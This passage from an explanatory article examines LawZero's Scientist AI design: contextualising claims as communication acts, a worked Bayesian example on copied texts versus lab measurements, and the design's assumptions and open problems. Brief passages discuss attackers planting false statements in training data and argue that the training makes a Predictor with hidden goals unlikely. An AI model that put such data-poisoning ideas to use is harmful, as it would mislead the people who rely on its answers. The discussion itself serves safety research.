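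**Contextualisation** turns every source into statements that are true as written. A direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem becomes a factual observation. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source made a statement, with its venue and date. The paper's example is a 2025 document in which the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The system treats as true only that the society made this claim. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

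**The theories** are causal models, programs that use each statement's causes and some random noise to calculate whether the statement is true. The prior gives every program some probability, for example based on its length.

**The Explainer** proposes unobserved statements that could account for a record. For a record that an author claimed X, it must include "X is true." It can also propose others, such as "the author had a financial motive."

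The Predictor is a neural network that assigns probabilities to all these statements. Its training objective reaches its minimum only when every answer matches the posterior, given the prior and a fixed dataset. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average its answers over several sets of statements from the Explainer.

Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Much of the paper argues that this makes a Predictor with hidden goals very unlikely. The separate variable for whether each claim is true matters more for a prior over theories.

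### A repeated claim and one measurement

Suppose the claim that no bacteria live in the human stomach starts with a probability of 50%. 500 texts state the claim, and a laboratory then grows bacteria from a stomach sample. These numbers are invented.

The texts could agree because the writers all copied one source, which had a 60% chance of being right, or because each writer checked the claim independently, with a 99.9% chance of being right. If the claim is true, the chance that all 500 texts assert it is 60% with copying and 61% with independent checking. If the claim is false, the chance is 40% with copying and practically zero with independent checking. The laboratory's result has a probability of 90% if the claim is false and, because samples are sometimes contaminated, 1% if it is true.

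The table gives the probability that the claim is true. The second measurement comes from another laboratory with unrelated sources of contamination.

| Starting point | After the texts | After one measurement | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying has a prior of 50% | 75% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Copying has a prior of 1% | 99% | 63% | 2% |
| A language model's odds of 500 to 1 serve as the prior | 99.8% | 85% | 6% |

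In the first row, one measurement outweighs 500 texts because copying makes the texts almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The measurement also raises the probability of copying from 62% to 98%, so the system would give less weight to the writers' agreement on related claims. The third row has no variable for copying, so the system can't infer that the agreement was weak evidence.

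The second row shows how much the result depends on the prior for copying. A full system would have to use evidence such as shared wording and errors to learn how often writers copy.

The result also depends on how contextualisation records the measurement. If the measurement comes from a journal article, contextualisation may record only a communication act, which is that the article reported it. If there is a 10% chance that the laboratory would have reported bacteria whatever it found, the probability of the claim in the first row falls to 27% instead of 3%.

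### What the design assumes

The first major assumption is that the best explanations of the data will usually include facts about the world as well as facts about what people say. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the theory more compact. If a compound has some property, that one fact can explain many statements about it in different contexts, whereas a model that only imitates writers has to account for each context separately. People's beliefs also generally have causes in the world. Finally, facts about the world constrain one another, whereas accurate records of what people wrote can contain contradictory claims.

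This argument's weakness is that a shared error can explain the texts just as compactly as the truth can. In the example, "everyone copied one source" explains the 500 texts about as well as the claim being true. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, models also did not generally favor correct answers over a consistent false rule. The assumption is therefore most plausible for claims whose truth would affect many measurements, and least plausible where nearly all the evidence is other text.

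The second assumption is that the distinction between "X is true" and "someone claimed X" carries over to fields with few verified facts. Bengio says in the talk that factual observations will supply little training data. To compensate, the design has the Predictor assign a probability to the truth of every claim it reads about, in every field.

That ensures an answer, but the variable's meaning may differ from its wording. "Acid causes ulcers" could come to mean "medical experts accept that acid causes ulcers". The two readings would fit the medical literature of 1980 about equally well and would differ mainly on claims that experts wrongly accept, which is where a better prior matters most. Bengio and colleagues expect the wrong reading to require extra bits, because it would fit badly with measurements, translations and contradictory statements taken together. This again depends on having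 measurements that bear on the claim.

When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning. He has arguments against it but can't completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. The test should compare only meanings, because rewarding agreement about which claims are true would bring back the errors the design is supposed to remove.

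The 2026 paper treats both assumptions as premises to test. Its proposed tests include comparing answers to the same claim in factual and reported form, checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and asking factual questions about subjects that appear in the training data mostly as reports.

### What the design leaves open

The paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm. It defines factual observations as measurements, computations and proofs, yet its verified facts include "The Earth orbits the Sun", which astronomers inferred from measurements. If well-established theories can enter the dataset as facts, someone has to decide which ones qualify, and in 1980 many doctors would have chosen the acid theory of ulcers. A theory entered as a fact has a probability of 100%, which no later experiment can lower.

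The prior is also not fully specified. The paper calls for a broad, neutral prior and gives description length as an example. In the talk, Bengio assumed "a fairly uninformed flat prior". A flat prior over the two force laws gives them even odds, while the length rule gave odds of 256 to 1 in one language and 1 to 16 in the other. Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 paper specifies which language to use.

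A bad prior could therefore still mislead the system, and the paper's guarantees don't cover that case. One result is that the Predictor rarely makes confident errors after enough training, provided it converges on the posterior, which the paper assumes. With a tolerance of 10%, a confident error means giving a claim a probability above 95% when the correct posterior is below 90%, or making the equivalent mistake near zero. But if the posterior itself is 99% for a false theory, a Predictor that also answers 99% hasn't made an error by this standard. The paper's main safety theorem also measures danger using the posterior, so it doesn't count a hazard that the posterior misses.

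### Starting from a pretrained model

The Predictor's prior is separate from its neural network's initial weights. The prior is part of the training target, so in theory the network ends up with the same answers whatever its initial weights. In practice, training stops before that point, and a network that began as a language model would probably keep some of its old answers, particularly on subjects that its new training rarely covered. Those subjects would include the little-documented theories for which text-based priors are often worst.

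Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that the Scientist AI doesn't start from a pretrained language model, though they suggest experiments that do. In the 2025 plan, the long-term version is trained from scratch, partly to avoid a tendency to imitate people, but the short-term version is an existing frontier model fine-tuned to generate explanations and act as a safety check. Early versions could therefore inherit the biases of text. A language model could also reintroduce these biases indirectly if it did the contextualisation or served as the Explainer.

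A direct test would train two Predictors on the same contextualised data, one from scratch and one starting from a pretrained language model. Both would assign probabilities to the pairs of popular errors and accurate rivals described earlier. If the pretrained version gave the popular errors higher probabilities relative to their rivals than the other version did, pretraining would be the likely cause.

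### Objections and replies

Another questioner at Bengio's talk worried that attackers could plant false statements once they knew how the system sorted its data. Bengio replied that a doubtful statement would enter only with its source and date, and that the factual category would be reserved for data known to be true. The 2026 paper adds that the system has to weigh the possibility that a planted claim is true against other explanations of why someone published it. It concedes that this doesn't stop attacks on the sorting program or attacks that affect the training data systematically. Source labels may also be of limited use, since most of the text that matched Chinese state media in the study described earlier didn't come from known government or news sites.

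The paper also considers the objection that contextualisation must take sides on whether contested statements can be true or false. It answers that "a named person said that red is the best colour" is true or false whatever one thinks about colours. This works for recording the statement, but the question of whether red is the best colour may still have no answer.

A more practical objection is that exact Bayesian inference is impossible at this scale. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and that until then the system should leave wide margins for error or decline to answer. A safety check can reasonably decline, but a system that weighs theories needs to assign each one some probability.

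The Predictor might also learn something that doesn't show up in its answers. Bengio accepts this, and claims only that the Predictor's confident answers become trustworthy as data and computing power grow.

### Comparing the options

LawZero has published much more argument than evidence. The 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to future work. LawZero's press release about it, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team proposes experiments to test them. LawZero's *Research* page summarises a non-technical overview of the design, in which a neutral estimator checks ideas from a separate generator. An experimental paper listed there tests whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal states, which is a different question.

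| Option | What it removes | What it needs | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length alone | The effect of popularity on the weights | Theories in a formal language, and a choice of language | Bengio and colleagues (2025) report that the neural methods they favour have handled only short theories in particular fields |
| Language model proposes, separate rule weighs | The same, but popularity still affects which theories enter the list | A rule for the prior, and a way to calculate the probability of the data | Working systems on small scientific problems, most with equal priors or hand-made rules |
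| Scientist AI, trained from scratch | In principle, the link between repetition and belief | A sorting program, a prior, enough measurements and very large amounts of computing | Formal arguments and proposed experiments |
| Scientist AI, started from a language model | Possibly less, since old answers may survive | The same, with less training from scratch | Proposed as an experiment |

A builder without a Predictor can still apply the central idea to a handful of theories. A person or a language model can list the main publications that assert each theory, group those that rely on the same study, and record the original measurements separately. A small Bayesian model like the one in the stomach example then gives each group of texts the weight of a single source. This takes considerable work for each theory, and the builder still has to estimate how reliable each source is. But anyone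 can inspect and change those estimates, unlike the frequencies inside a language model.
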